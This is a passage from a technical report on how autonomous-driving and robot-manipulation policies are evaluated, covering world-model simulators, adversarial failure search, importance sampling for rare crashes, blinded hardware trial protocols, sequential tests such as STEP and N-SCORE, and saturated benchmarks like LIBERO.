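Written reasoning is currently most useful for debugging. If a car brakes for no visible cause and its log lists a vehicle in the next lane as the lead vehicle, an engineer can test whether that vehicle caused the braking by erasing it and rerunning the scene.

Agreement between stated reasoning and motion is also a reasonable training signal, although rewarding it may have side effects. Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on CausalDriveBench was 34 points lower than that of a general-purpose model from the family that supplied its backbone, while OpenREAD's was only 2 points lower than that of its own counterpart. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's larger drop comes from its reward for matching reasoning and path, but they compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models. A safety case still has to rest on how the trained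 policy drives, whatever signal was used to train it.

Disagreement between the stated reason and the path can be used as a warning sign alongside other signals. At the current rate of false alarms, it is better suited to marking drives for review than to triggering an emergency stop, which can itself cause a collision.

A model's written reasoning should not yet count as evidence of what caused its motion. To show that its car brakes in time for hidden pedestrians, a developer might offer logs in which the model wrote that it was slowing for one. Those logs do not show when the car braked, and measured braking times would support the claim without any text. To argue that the stated reason produced the braking, the developer would have to show that changing the reason changes the path to match, and that erasing the pedestrian removes both the reason and the braking. It would also need this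 evidence for the model that runs in the car. With Alpamayo, that would be a smaller model, because NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers.

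## Testing in simulation and estimating rare failures

In a simulator, a policy can carry out its plans and hit a simulated pedestrian without hurting anyone. Engineers use simulation both to find failures and to estimate how often they would happen on the road, and they need to choose scenes differently for each purpose. Both results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality, so engineers have to test the simulator too.

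### Four kinds of simulation

Log replay takes the fewest resources of any kind of simulation. It can show whether a car leaves the road or reacts late, but not how a merge would turn out, because other road users repeat their recorded motion however the car being tested moves.

Reactive simulation adds road users who respond to the car. Some follow simple rules, such as keeping a set gap to the vehicle ahead, while token-based traffic models control others. Engineers can use it to test merging and giving way, but the results depend on how readily the simulated drivers yield.

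A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that produces them. Game engines such as CARLA draw the images from 3D models. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA benchmarks out of its evaluation because a policy can overfit to game-engine images and a few scripted scenes. Other simulators reconstruct the street from a recorded drive. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a very large number of soft, coloured blobs to the recorded images, then uses them to draw the street from nearby viewpoints. The result looks like the real street, but the images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, for instance when it swerves, because the cameras never recorded some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van.

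A generative world model produces new images from earlier ones and the car's actions. It can fill in the far side of the van or add a pedestrian who was never there, but nothing guarantees that what it adds is correct.

| Kind of simulation | Faults it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Drifting, late braking, leaving the road | Nobody reacts to the car |
| Reactive traffic | Unsafe merging, pushing in, waiting forever | Simulated drivers may yield too often or too rarely |
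| Reconstructed sensor data | Errors that begin in the camera images | Images break down far from the recorded path |
| Generative world model | Errors in rare scenes that nobody has recorded | Objects and physics may be wrong in ways that look right |

### World models as test environments

*X-World 1.6* (2026) and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describe much the same test loop:

1. The run begins with a recorded stretch before the event, so that the policy has time to notice what is happening.
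2. The policy receives camera images and outputs a plan.
3. The simulator moves the car along the first part of the plan and updates the scene.
4. The world model generates the next images from the earlier ones and the updated scene, and the loop returns to step 2.

These models are also getting faster. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports four frames per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. If a model is slower, the simulation can pause until the images are ready, unless the test includes hardware that has to run in real time.

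Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February, adapting it from Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. The model generates both camera images and lidar readings, because Waymo's cars use both. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the behaviour of other road users, or the weather. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would detect in the same scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant, but its post contains no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road.

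The British company Wayve builds its GAIA models for the same purpose. *GAIA-2* (2025) generated consistent multi-camera video of roads in the UK, the US and Germany. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. It can create dangerous variations of a scene and show the same scene as different vehicles' cameras would record it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that simulated results closely match road results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. Outsiders would need the paired simulation and road results to check how closely they match.

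NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, is a more general model for robots and cars that handles language, images, video, sound and actions. NVIDIA offers versions with 16 and 64 billion parameters. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes better environments for closed-loop training as an expected benefit of the model, so a test team would have to adapt and validate it before using it.

All these models learn mostly from video, and ordinary video contains few crashes. The carmaker Xiaomi therefore added crashes from game engines and other video generators to its training data, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). Errors in those simulated crashes can carry over into what the model learns about collisions.

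### A planner that scored better and crashed more

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used OmniDreams to test a planner being adapted to a new vehicle in a new city. The researchers ran 90 four-second events, short enough for the generated images to stay undistorted, and the planner made a new plan every 0.53 seconds. They first trained the planner to imitate local driving, then tried three kinds of reinforcement learning.

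| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of local drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole predicted path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then reward on recorded images with the car's own state updated | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

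The version with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed only the speed given to the planner. The start of its plans averaged 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. An error like this barely affects the score of a single plan. When the researchers made the start of recorded human trajectories 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001. But the car follows only the start of each plan before replanning from its new speed. If nothing counteracted the error, seven plans would add almost 5 metres per second, or about 18 km/h.

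The drop in success from 84.4% to 78.1% amounts to about six of the 90 events. When the researchers repeated the training on NAVSIM data, the same reward slightly raised closed-loop success, from 88.3% to 89.6%. An open-loop reward therefore does not always make driving worse, although the speed test gives a convincing explanation of why it did in the original training.

The best version was trained on recorded images, and only the car's own speed and position changed in response to its actions. A run took 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds with generated video. The faster simulation was enough to correct the planner's fault because the fault was in how it handled speed. This version had never trained on the generated video used to test it, which makes its result more convincing. All the closed-loop results come from simulation, and none of them is a crash rate for real roads. Half of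 the 90 events were ones the released planner had failed in an open-loop test.

### Waymo's Simulator and Critic

Waymo's Simulator combines an explicit description of the scene, including objects and the road layout, with generative models that turn this description into camera and lidar data. An automated Critic checks the results for collisions, traffic violations, uncomfortable braking and awkward turns. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic examines the millions of miles driven on the road each week and tens of billions of simulated miles.

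Waymo uses the Simulator and the Critic together to improve its driving model. The Critic flags poor driving in logs from driverless cars, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. The Simulator then tests the retrained model, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. A release must still pass Waymo's separate safety review.

Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". That risk remains even with a Critic, because the two share a foundation model. Suppose the driving model makes 1,000 errors in simulation and the Critic normally misses 5% of errors. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the Critic would miss 50. But suppose 100 of the errors come from something the foundation model represents badly, and the Critic misses 90% of those. It would then miss 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, a total of 135, although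 a test on ordinary errors would still show a miss rate of 5%.

The explicit scene description helps because software can calculate from positions whether two objects touch, without relying on a learned model, but it doesn't help with objects missing from the description. To look for shared errors, a team can have people or an unrelated model review a random sample of runs that the Critic passed. It can also plant known faults in the driving model, or check whether the Critic would have flagged real collisions and complaints using only data from before they happened.

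### Checking the simulator against reality

An inaccurate simulator can miss a failure that would happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or show a failure that would not happen, which is a false alarm. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 of the studies used more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change the outcome of a test.

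Realism scores are the usual check on simulated traffic. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with the recorded ones on time to collision, strongest acceleration and relative speed. Similar distributions are a good sign but don't show that simulated drivers react for the right reasons. Suppose 3% of recorded drivers brake hard, always because someone cuts in. A simulator in which a random 3% brake hard would match that figure, but its drivers would ignore a car that cuts in. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes matching traffic statistics from reacting plausibly to anything the car being tested does. A safety test needs plausible reactions, so engineers should also change the car's actions and check how the other drivers respond.

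In paired runs, engineers drive a scene on a track and repeat it in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) did this with a slow test vehicle that needed only 18 centimetres to brake. The simulation underestimated the braking distance by 12%. It underestimated the turning radius by 0.81 metres in left turns but only 0.16 metres in right turns, perhaps because its developers had calibrated it on right turns. The turning errors disappeared when the real vehicle drove in simulated surroundings. The errors may be different for a full-size car, but engineers should check each manoeuvre separately because a simulation can be more accurate for one than for another.

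Paired runs can also show whether the simulator reaches the right verdict. These figures for 200 runs are invented:

| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 180 | 6 |
| Failed in simulation | 4 | 10 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 95% of runs, only slightly more than the 92% a simulator would achieve by passing every run. This simulator missed 6 of the 16 real failures. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses is about 15% to 65%.

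A simulator may still rank policies correctly when its failure rates are wrong. Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving policy and found the same ranking in its world model as on real vehicles, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. The probability of matching a ranking of six versions by chance is 1 in 720. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84. Xiaomi doesn't explain the negative sign, but it probably means that one measure counts successes and the other failures. With only six versions, the confidence interval for the −0.88 correlation is wide, roughly −0.99 to −0.24. Xiaomi also presents the two behaviours as examples, so others may match less well.

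Engineers can use paired runs to correct a simulated average as well. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with $n$ scenes that have both a real result $F$ and a simulated result $G$, and add $k$ scenes with only a simulated result $G'$. They estimate the real average as

$$\hat\mu = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G' - \bar G)$$

where a bar means an average and $\beta$ reflects how strongly real results change with simulated ones. Suppose the car's smallest gap to a pedestrian in 100 paired runs averages 2.0 metres on the track and 2.3 metres in simulation. In another 10,000 simulated runs it averages 2.5 metres. The paired scenes were apparently a little harder than usual, and with $\beta = 0.8$ the corrected estimate is 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.16 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out.

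With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance falls to a fraction

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

of what the real runs alone would give, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. For $\rho = 0.8$ this is 0.37, so the 100 track runs are worth about 273. For $\rho = 0.3$ they are worth only 110. The method improves estimates of averages. For rare failures it is much less useful, because 100 paired runs without a collision contain no evidence on whether real and simulated collisions go together. Luo and colleagues say that rare, extreme results need separate work.

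### Images that change the driving

In *RECAST* (2026), a camera-driven planner avoided collisions in 63.0% of simulated runs when the simulator drew the other vehicles using models that included the sides missing from the recording, and in 22.2% when it drew them another way. The planner, streets, routes and starting positions were the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 26 to 56 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of the two figures must therefore be badly wrong as an estimate for real driving, though the experiment doesn't establish whether 63.0% is right.

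To check for this problem, a tester can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and run the policy on both the real and the simulated images, with the same random starting noise. If the plans differ, the difference in images caused it. The tester should look at the largest differences as well as the average, and should check scenes with small or partly hidden people separately. This test covers only viewpoints on the recorded path, so it should also include some real drives that swerve the way the policy does in simulation.

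*Cam2Sim* (2026) instead compares complete drives by the same driving system in a real vehicle, in plain CARLA, and in CARLA with reconstructed images. The system's path was closer to its real-world path with the reconstructed images than in plain CARLA, although these results are preliminary.

The software around the policy also needs checking. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the controller in Bench2Drive steers towards the next point on the route by itself and can overrule the policy. A policy's good score may therefore be partly due to the controller.

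### Searching for failures

A scenario catalogue is the simplest way to look for failures. It lists situations such as a stopped car ahead or a pedestrian behind a van, with a range of distances and speeds for each. Catalogues can reveal serious faults quickly. *LaWanle* cites a test modelled on Euro NCAP's crash scenarios in which two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, hit a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in 89% and 93% of runs. But a catalogue covers only what its writers thought of, and testing every combination of even six settings with ten values each takes a million runs per scenario.

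Optimisation concentrates the search on the combinations of settings most likely to be dangerous. The engineer picks a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. A run where the car stops two metres from the pedestrian is a better starting point than one where it stops ten metres away. An algorithm makes small changes to the most dangerous runs, or fits a statistical model that predicts which settings to try next. The engineer has to limit the search to situations that the car should handle, because otherwise the algorithm will generate runs where the pedestrian steps out one metre ahead of the car and no driver could stop.

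Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee and colleagues developed it in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each time step $t$, the search picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a sensor error or a change in the pedestrian's speed. With $s_t$ for the situation at that moment, the aim is

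$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{for runs that end in a failure}$$

The search is a reinforcement learning problem. The reward includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so an unlikely disturbance lowers it more than a likely one, and a run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty. Suppose a pedestrian causes a collision by suddenly sprinting, which has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Another collision needs three smaller disturbances with probabilities of 1 in 50, 1 in 40 and 1 in 20, or 1 in 40,000 together. The logarithms are −16.1 and −10.6, so the second collision receives a higher reward, though an engineer looking only for extreme events might have missed it.

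Early versions of adaptive stress testing for cars found many collisions that were the pedestrian's fault. In 2019 Corso and colleagues changed the reward to favour improper driving by the car and failures unlike those already found. The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to it. For example, a thousand separate paths, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to one in a million.

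In learned adversarial traffic, the other simulated road users are trained to create danger for the car being tested. Almost every moment of ordinary driving is safe and therefore useless for this training, so *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), by Feng and colleagues, removes the uneventful moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. The resulting simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. The researchers recorded how much more likely each move was than in normal traffic, which also let them estimate crash rates. They tested a real automated car on tracks with virtual traffic around it and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary sampling.

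Later work has mostly aimed at more realistic attackers. *Safe-Sim*, from 2024, steers a diffusion model of traffic towards collisions while keeping the vehicles' motion plausible. TeraSim, an open-source simulator from 2025, builds on the work of Feng's group to search for unknown failures and estimate crash rates. World models such as GAIA-3 can also supply the camera images for dangerous scenes. A large collection of failures doesn't show how often they happen, even if the attackers are realistic. To estimate that, engineers need to know how likely each tested situation is on the road.

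### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to sample situations as often as they occur on the road and count the failures. If the probability of failure is $P$ and the team makes $N$ runs, the standard error as a share of $P$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P N}}$$

If $P$ is one in a million, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% requires $N$ to be about 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail. At 17 seconds per run, as for Zhu and colleagues' generated video, these runs would take one graphics processor 54 years.

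Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the test and then gives each failure less weight. With $p(x)$ for the probability of a situation $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ for its probability in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whenever three conditions coincide, and that they are independent:

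| Condition | On the road | In the test | Road divided by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She steps out from between parked cars | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 | 0.01 |
| Low sun shines into the camera | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.02 |
| The road is wet and reflects the sun | 1 in 50 | 2 in 5 | 0.05 |

On the road, all three coincide once in a million drives down the street. In the test they coincide once in ten runs, and each failure has a weight of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001. Ninety failures in 900 runs give an estimate of 90 × 0.00001 / 900, which is one in a million. The relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1 \times 900)}$, or 10%. The estimate now takes a little over four hours instead of 54 years.

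The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities of conditions on the road are accurate. If wet roads are more common when the sun is low, for instance on winter mornings, the three conditions are not independent. If one in ten roads is wet then, the failure is five times as likely as estimated, and running more simulations won't correct the error.

Multilevel splitting is an alternative when nobody knows in advance which conditions to make more common. The team picks a measure of how close a run is to a collision, keeps the most dangerous tenth of its runs, and continues each from its most dangerous moment with new random events. Six such levels reach a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. In the ideal case, estimating that probability with a 10% standard error takes about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. In practice it takes more, because runs that share a beginning resemble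 each other. The method also works poorly for failures without earlier near misses, such as when a car does not detect a fallen motorcyclist.

### When the sampling scheme misses a failure

Suppose the same car also fails to detect trailers with a low, empty bed. This failure happens only in ordinary conditions, when none of the three events in the table occurs, and its probability is four in a million. The true failure rate is then five in a million.

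Ordinary conditions make up 96.5% of drives on the road but only 15% of runs in the test. The trailer failure is therefore 6.4 times rarer in the test than on the road, and the chance that it appears in 900 runs is about one in 1,800. The team will almost certainly report a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10%. The true rate is five times higher, and the standard error does not reflect this difference. A single trailer failure in the test would have a weight of 6.4 and raise the estimate from one in a million to more than 7,000 in a million.

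Several checks can expose such a gap:

- Average the weights of all runs, including those without a failure. The result should be close to 1. If the scheme had tested only wet roads, the average would be 0.02, because the dry roads that make up the other 98% would be missing. In the trailer example this check finds nothing, since the test includes ordinary conditions but too few of them.
- Check whether one failure dominates the total. If it does, both the estimate and its standard error are unreliable.
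- Make a large number of plain runs without changing any probabilities. A million of them cost 1% as much as the full plain estimate. The team would expect one failure from its estimate but about five from the true rate, and five or more would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time if the estimate were right.
- Search again with a different method. If two independent searches each find ten kinds of failure and share five, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, of which the team has found 15. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy ones.

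A team can also draw some of the runs in every test from the distribution of situations on real roads. If a tenth of all runs come from that distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10. This limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make the trailer much easier to find.

### Choices and stopping rules

A test team should start with the simulator that needs the least compute to reproduce the hazard. Replay is enough to test a car that drifts out of its lane. Testing a merge requires traffic that reacts to the car, and testing for a pedestrian hidden by glare requires realistic images. The team should reserve compute-heavy runs for hazards that depend on images and for checking a sample of the results from simpler simulators.

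Developers also have to keep the search for failures separate from the estimate of how often they occur. Once they have trained the model on the failures they found, they can use those scenes to check whether a repair still works, but not to estimate the failure rate. The estimate needs new scenes and, after each major repair, often a new sampling scheme, because the remaining failures may occur in different conditions.

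The team should write down its stopping rules before the first run:

1. Stop searching when new failures are nearly always of a known kind. By a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of failures. If 200 failures include four kinds seen once, the chance is about 2%. This applies only to failures that the search method can reach, so the team should run at least two methods.
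2. Fix the number of estimation runs in advance, or use a statistical test designed for repeated looks. A team that checks after every batch and stops at the first good result can pass an unsafe car by luck.
3. Include the simulator's own error in the result. Suppose the claim allows two failures per million drives and the estimate is one per million, or at most 1.2 after allowing for two standard errors. If the paired runs show that the simulator might catch only 35% of real failures, the rate could be as high as 1.2 / 0.35 = 3.4 per million. The car hasn't passed, and only more paired runs on a track can settle the question.
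4. Stop the estimate if a serious failure appears in ordinary conditions. The sampling scheme has probably missed something, and the team has to find the cause before it makes a new estimate.
5. If the budget runs out first, record the result as inconclusive. The team can then narrow the ODD, for example by excluding wet roads in low sun, or ask for more test time.

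## Testing robot policies on physical hardware

Simulators only approximate contact, so teams also have to test a robot policy on the real machine. These trials are slow because each one takes up a robot and an operator, and someone has to prepare and reset the scene. A failure can also damage the robot or its surroundings (Holiday Robotics, 2026, *HolidayFactory 1.0*). Studies therefore often run only 10 to 60 trials per policy (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). With so few trials, a small bias or a little luck can determine the result.

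### How trials become biased

Suppose a team compares an old and a new policy for putting a mug in a sink. After each trial, someone puts the mug back by hand and may place it slightly closer to where the new policy does well. Conditions also drift during the day as the light changes, the motors warm up and the gripper pads wear. If both policies succeed 60% of the time in morning light and 80% in afternoon light, testing the old one in the morning and the new one in the afternoon will make the new one appear 20 percentage points better.

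An evaluator who knows which policy is running may give the new one ten more seconds before ending the trial. If the team hasn't agreed in advance whether a mug left leaning against the tap counts as a success, it may also decide after learning which policy put the mug there.

### A trial protocol

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) uses a protocol that deals with most of these problems. A large behaviour model (LBM) is the institute's term for a policy trained on many tasks. Steps 2 to 5 and 7 below follow this protocol, and steps 1 and 6 are additions that a safety case needs.

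1. Before the first run, write down the claim, the number of trials, the time limit, and the rules for discarding a trial, for example after a camera fault.
2. Choose starting conditions that cover the range in the claim, and photograph each one. Toyota's evaluators saw the photograph laid over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched.
3. Run every policy once from the same starting condition, in random order, before moving to the next condition. Changes in the light then affect all policies about equally.
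4. Hide from the evaluator which policy is running.
5. Score each trial with written yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot grasped the mug and whether it dropped it.
6. Record harm and near-harm separately from success. Harm includes injuries and broken objects. Near-harm includes contact above a force limit, an emergency stop, and any moment when someone had to step back.
7. Have other people rescore a sample of the trials.

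A trial's time limit can change the measured success rate. Toyota's robots turned a mug the right way up more often on hardware than in simulation, although simulation is usually easier. When the team cut the hardware runs off at the simulator's time limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

Step 6 is necessary because a robot can knock a glass off the counter and still put the mug in the sink. That trial counts as a success, so a table of success rates would not show that the glass fell.

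### What ten successes in ten trials show

The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. With a share $\hat p$ of successes in $n$ trials, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
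| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed in every trial in about 6% of ten-trial tests. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has no width when every trial succeeds, so it would put the true rate at exactly 100% after a single successful trial.

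To support a claim of very high reliability, a team can calculate how long a run without failure would have to be before luck became an unlikely explanation. For a success rate of 99.9% and 95% confidence, it needs

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so } n = 2{,}995$$

At three minutes per trial, including the reset, 3,000 trials take about 150 hours. One failure raises the number of trials required to about 4,740.

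High success rates matter because robots repeat their work. Holiday Robotics calculates that, if jobs are independent, a policy with a 95% success rate completes 20 in a row 36% of the time, while a policy with a 99% rate does so 82% of the time. Fifty successes in 50 trials are not enough to tell which of these two rates a policy has.

### Stopping early without more false claims

A team that plans 50 trials of each policy makes a false positive more likely if it stops after 15 because the difference looks significant, or adds another 20 because the result is still unclear after 50. With an ordinary significance test that has a 5% false positive rate, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant one raises that rate to about 14%.

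A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results. In STEP, Snyder and colleagues' method, the team first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring a winner. STEP spreads that chance evenly over the trials, so with a maximum of 500 per policy and a limit of 5%, each new pair of trials can add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a wrong result. Before testing starts, a computer works out which combinations of successes are lopsided enough to justify stopping after each pair. The team looks up its current totals after every pair and either stops or continues.

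In one test, a two-armed robot folded a towel in 56% of 50 trials with an early version of a policy and in 92% with a later one. With STEP, a sequential test, the team could have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum number of trials it had set. Two vision-language-action models (VLAs) had much closer success rates at putting a carrot on a plate, 68% and 76%, and STEP reached no decision after 100 trials of each. The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. The saving over a fixed number of trials can be larger or smaller than this, depending on the gap between the policies' success rates.

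Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded outcomes, such as the share of steps completed. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evidence starts at $X_0 = 1$. After trial $n$, with scores between 0 and 1 for the old policy ($r_{0,n}$) and the new one ($r_{1,n}$), it becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr)$$

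The stake $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, can depend on earlier trials but not on the current one. The team declares the new policy better if the evidence $X_n$ reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it. If the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 every time, with a stake of 0.5, the evidence grows by 20% with each pair of trials and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

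The researchers applied both methods to trials that the Toyota team had already run, to find out when it could have stopped.

| Test plan | Simulated trials | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 2,000 | 500 |
| Sequential, success or failure only (STEP) | 1,280 | 376 |
| Sequential, graded scores (N-SCORE) | 598 | 286 |

Graded scores therefore saved 70% of the trials in simulation but only 43% on hardware. Compared with STEP, they saved 53% and 24%, respectively. When the robot sliced an apple, graded scores separated the policies after 29 trials each, while success alone did not separate them after 50. But a policy can earn more partial credit without finishing the task more often, for instance by carrying a mug further before dropping it, so a team making a claim about finished tasks still has to test completion directly.

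### Correcting a simulator with real trials

SureSim, from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, does for robot arms much what Luo and colleagues' method does for driving, and its intervals remain valid with few real trials. It needs $n$ set-ups with both a real score $Y_i$ and a simulated score $f_i$, plus $N$ set-ups with only a simulated score:

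$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i$$

The first term measures the simulator's bias, and the second is the average over all simulated trials. Suppose 50 real trials have an average score of 0.70, and the same 50 set-ups average 0.80 in simulation. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10. If all 1,000 simulated set-ups average 0.76, the corrected estimate is 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. This is lower than 0.70 because the 50 set-ups were apparently easier than average.

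As in driving, the gain depends on how strongly the real and simulated scores correlate. If both have the same variance and their correlation is 0.8, the variance of the estimate in this example is 43% of that from the real trials alone, so the 50 real trials are as precise as about 116 would be without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.5 there is no gain. At zero the variance nearly doubles, because the simulator adds only noise.

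Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25% for a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and by over 20% for another at 0.59. At a correlation of about −0.05, it saved no trials. To get even moderate correlations, the researchers used the same random seeds in both settings and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly shifted starting positions. A team should measure the correlation on a small set of paired real and simulated trials before running a large simulation.

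### One laboratory and many evaluators

The Toyota team used its protocol to test whether training on many tasks helps a robot perform a particular one. It trained LBMs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted them to single tasks, and compared them with policies trained only on those tasks. The study included 1,800 real trials, 50 for each policy, task and condition. Under normal conditions, the adapted LBMs succeeded significantly more often in two of three familiar tasks on hardware, and in two of five new, longer ones. In simulation, they needed less than 30% of the task-specific data to match the single-task policies.

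The team chose tasks in which it expected policies to succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to detect at that rate. The success rates can therefore be used to rank the policies, but not to predict how reliable a robot would be in someone's kitchen. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, and the team found after the trials that it had scaled the training data incorrectly.

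Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.3% of them. That rate of disagreement hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time, but it would undermine a claim of 99.9% success. Over 2,995 trials, it would leave about 69 verdicts in doubt.

RoboArena spreads testing across many evaluators who use the same type of robot. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes RoboArena's double-blind comparisons, in which people say which of two policies did better. RoboArena combines these preferences into a ranking. It also has progress scores. When Snyder and colleagues reanalysed these scores for four policies, the N-SCORE method separated all four after 1,419 trials, while an older method still could not separate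 two of them after 1,881.

A network of evaluators can cover more rooms and objects than one laboratory, but it has less control over each trial. An evaluator's preference also doesn't show why they chose one policy over another. For example, they may prefer a fast policy that bumps the table to a slow one that avoids unwanted contact.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong thing

Many published comparisons use no hardware. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers from March 2026 alone that reported results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions. Scores on LIBERO are close to the maximum, and six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. With 2,000 episodes per model, the number used in *DeepInsight II* (2026), a score of 97.9% has a 95% confidence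 interval of about 97.2% to 98.4%, which is too wide to distinguish it from 98.1%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small network that received a task number instead of the written instruction. It had about 90 million parameters and no large-scale training on robot data. It scored 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% on LIBERO's four parts, within a percentage point of the best published result on three of them. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't show that a policy understands language. The same network scored only 60% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best result was 96%, and 19% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79%.

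Only 19.8% of the claims to a new LIBERO record were provably significant. Many of the others may be real improvements, but the papers reported only average scores, which are often not enough to tell. In CALVIN, another benchmark, the blocks start in the same positions in every test. When the researchers moved them to other positions within the range used in training, one policy went from completing an average of 4.17 tasks out of five to 3.14. New starting positions in LIBERO changed scores by less than a point, so memorising the official positions does not explain the high scores on that benchmark.

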